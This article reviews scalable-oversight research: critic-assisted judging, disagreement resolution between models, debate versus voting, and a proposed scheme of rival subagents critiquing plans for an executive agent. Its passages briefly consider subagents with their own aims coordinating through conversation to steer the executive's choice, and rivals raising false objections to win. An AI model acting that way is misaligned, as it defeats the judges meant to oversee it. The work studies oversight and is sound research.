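*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of debate in which neither side has to defend a position it considers wrong. A proposer solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

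The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100, when a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters proposed and criticised solutions to the programming tasks.

| What the judge saw | Judge with 35 billion parameters | Judge with 122 billion |
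|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| The solution and its author's defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| The solution and the critic's opening statement | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| A full debate with rebuttals | 83.3 | 83.7 |

The condition in which the judge sees only the solution is the closest to an executive scoring a finished option. Adding the author's defence made little difference to either judge's score. A single statement from the critic raised the weaker judge's score by 18.5 points and the stronger judge's by 4.6. The rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

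The researchers tested five pairs of models. Full debate beat the author's defence by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge halved one of the gains, to 7.3 points, because the judge then did better without the critic. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation, since replacing the critic with a second author defending its own solution didn't help on the programming tasks.

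Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one of the two pairs where the critic did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The explanation is tentative because it rests on five pairs, but it is easy to test in advance on tasks with known answers.

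In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A company that trusted its critic could have asked the critic for the verdict and skipped the judge. If the critic might have its own aims, the judge's checking is the only protection, but the critics in this experiment had no instructions to mislead anyone. The experiment also did not involve a choice between rival solutions.

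### Disagreement resolution

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding persuasion is the wrong approach when the judge is weak. Its method borrows from human mediation. Two models that have given different answers try to find the crux, the premise or step they actually disagree about. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

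The researchers used very hard questions from science and other academic fields, and kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma-3-4B. In another condition, the judge read five turns of argument from each model, but neither model saw the other's arguments. This condition is the closest in these experiments to an executive choosing between two separate proposals.

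| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate cases | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *No judge: always take the better model's answer* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. It scored lower than presenting the two cases separately in 8 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and led by at most 3 points in the other four. Letting the models attack each other seems to have made the choice harder for these judges.

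Disagreement resolution did much better than debate on average, but the results differed greatly between pairs of models. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution scored below the two separate cases. For that pair, always trusting the model that was usually better would have beaten every method, without any conversation.

The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. Using GPT-4o and Claude, and adding GPT-4 as a stronger judge, Jiang and colleagues found that their method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger levels. They suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict in a debate. If so, executives built on current models, which are far stronger than any of these judges, may need the method less.

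The method also leaves the judge little to decide. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both models settle on the wrong answer, the judge is therefore unlikely to correct them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest. If subagents had their own aims, the method would let them make the executive's choice and use their conversation to coordinate.

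### Discussion and voting

Agents in a multi-agent debate resolve disagreements much as they would in an ordinary discussion. These debates usually end in agreement or a majority vote, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), so any improvement over a single agent could come from the discussion or just from the vote.

*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi and colleagues, credits the vote with most of it. The paper models each agent as holding a degree of belief p in the right answer and updating it after hearing the others. Under the model's assumptions, belief follows what mathematicians call a martingale:

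```
average of p in the next round, given everything so far = p in this round
```

Talking can move an individual agent towards the right answer or away from it, but on average it does neither.

A simplified example shows why voting can then be better. Suppose three of five agents have the right answer, and in each round every agent copies a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself. They eventually all agree, and the agreed answer is right 60% of the time, whereas a vote at the start would certainly have been right. If only two agents had the right answer, the vote would fail and the discussion would succeed 40% of the time. Across many questions on which each agent is independently right 60% of the time, voting at the start gives 68% accuracy, compared with 60% for talking until everyone agrees.

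Agents that copy at random ignore the reasons they hear, however. If good reasons make an agent more likely to leave a wrong answer than a right one, discussion can beat the vote. Jiang and colleagues' data allow a check. From the share of each kind of move that they report, one can calculate how often each model switched to the other's answer:

| Model | Switched when it was wrong | Switched when it was right |
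|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o gave up its answer in almost every disagreement, whether or not it was right, as the martingale model would predict. Kimi was much more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, and its pair gained the most from discussion. So the theorem seems to describe some models well and others badly, and newer reasoning models may be more like Kimi.

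Comparisons that account for compute have mostly favoured voting over debate. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which discussion did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. The medical committee that Ji and colleagues tested in 2026 scored about one point higher than a vote but used twice as many tokens. In a 2024 comparison by Chen and colleagues, described in the literature review, weighting votes by each agent's confidence worked slightly better than an ordinary vote once the researchers had calibrated the confidence estimates.

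### Rival subagents as critics

An executive can add the useful part of debate to ordinary selection by having the subagents criticise each other's plans:

1. Each subagent submits a plan before it sees any other.
2. The executive scores the plans and picks the two best.
3. The author of each of these receives the other's plan and writes one criticism. It must name the step that would fail and a way to check, or admit that it found no serious fault.
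4. The executive checks what it can and scores both plans again. It then chooses one, rejects them all or asks for more information.

The experiments support some of these details. One round should be enough, since neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues found any benefit in more. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree, while the debaters that did badly in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had to defend a fixed answer for five turns. Limiting the criticism to the two highest-scoring plans also saves work. If every subagent criticised every other plan, eight subagents would write 56 criticisms instead of two. These are also the plans the executive is most likely to have overrated.

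A rival's criticism is worth something only if it depends on whether the plan is actually flawed. Suppose 40% of the leading plans have a serious hidden flaw. A rival reports 70% of these flaws, but also raises a false alarm about 20% of the sound plans. After an objection, the chance that the plan is flawed is

```
(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 70%
```

If the rival finds nothing, the chance falls to 20%. But a rival that wants to win may object to everything, and then an objection leaves the chance at 40%. The executive can counter this by giving no weight to objections it can't check, but it will then miss some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. It can also use a separate critic with no plan of its own. This critic gains nothing by exaggerating, but it may not search as hard as a rival would, and it won't have spent hours on the same problem.

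Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues compared this hybrid with plain selection from the same plans. In their closest results, a critic helped judges assess a single solution, but an argument between two models made it harder for judges to choose between the models' answers. The difference may come from the fixed positions, the length of the exchange or the weakness of Jiang and colleagues' judges.

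A company could find out which result applies to its own executive agent by using past tasks where it can test every plan. The executive would choose from the same plans once without criticism, once with criticism from rival subagents, and once with criticism from a separate model. The run without criticism should get extra plans or extra scoring so that all three use the same amount of compute.
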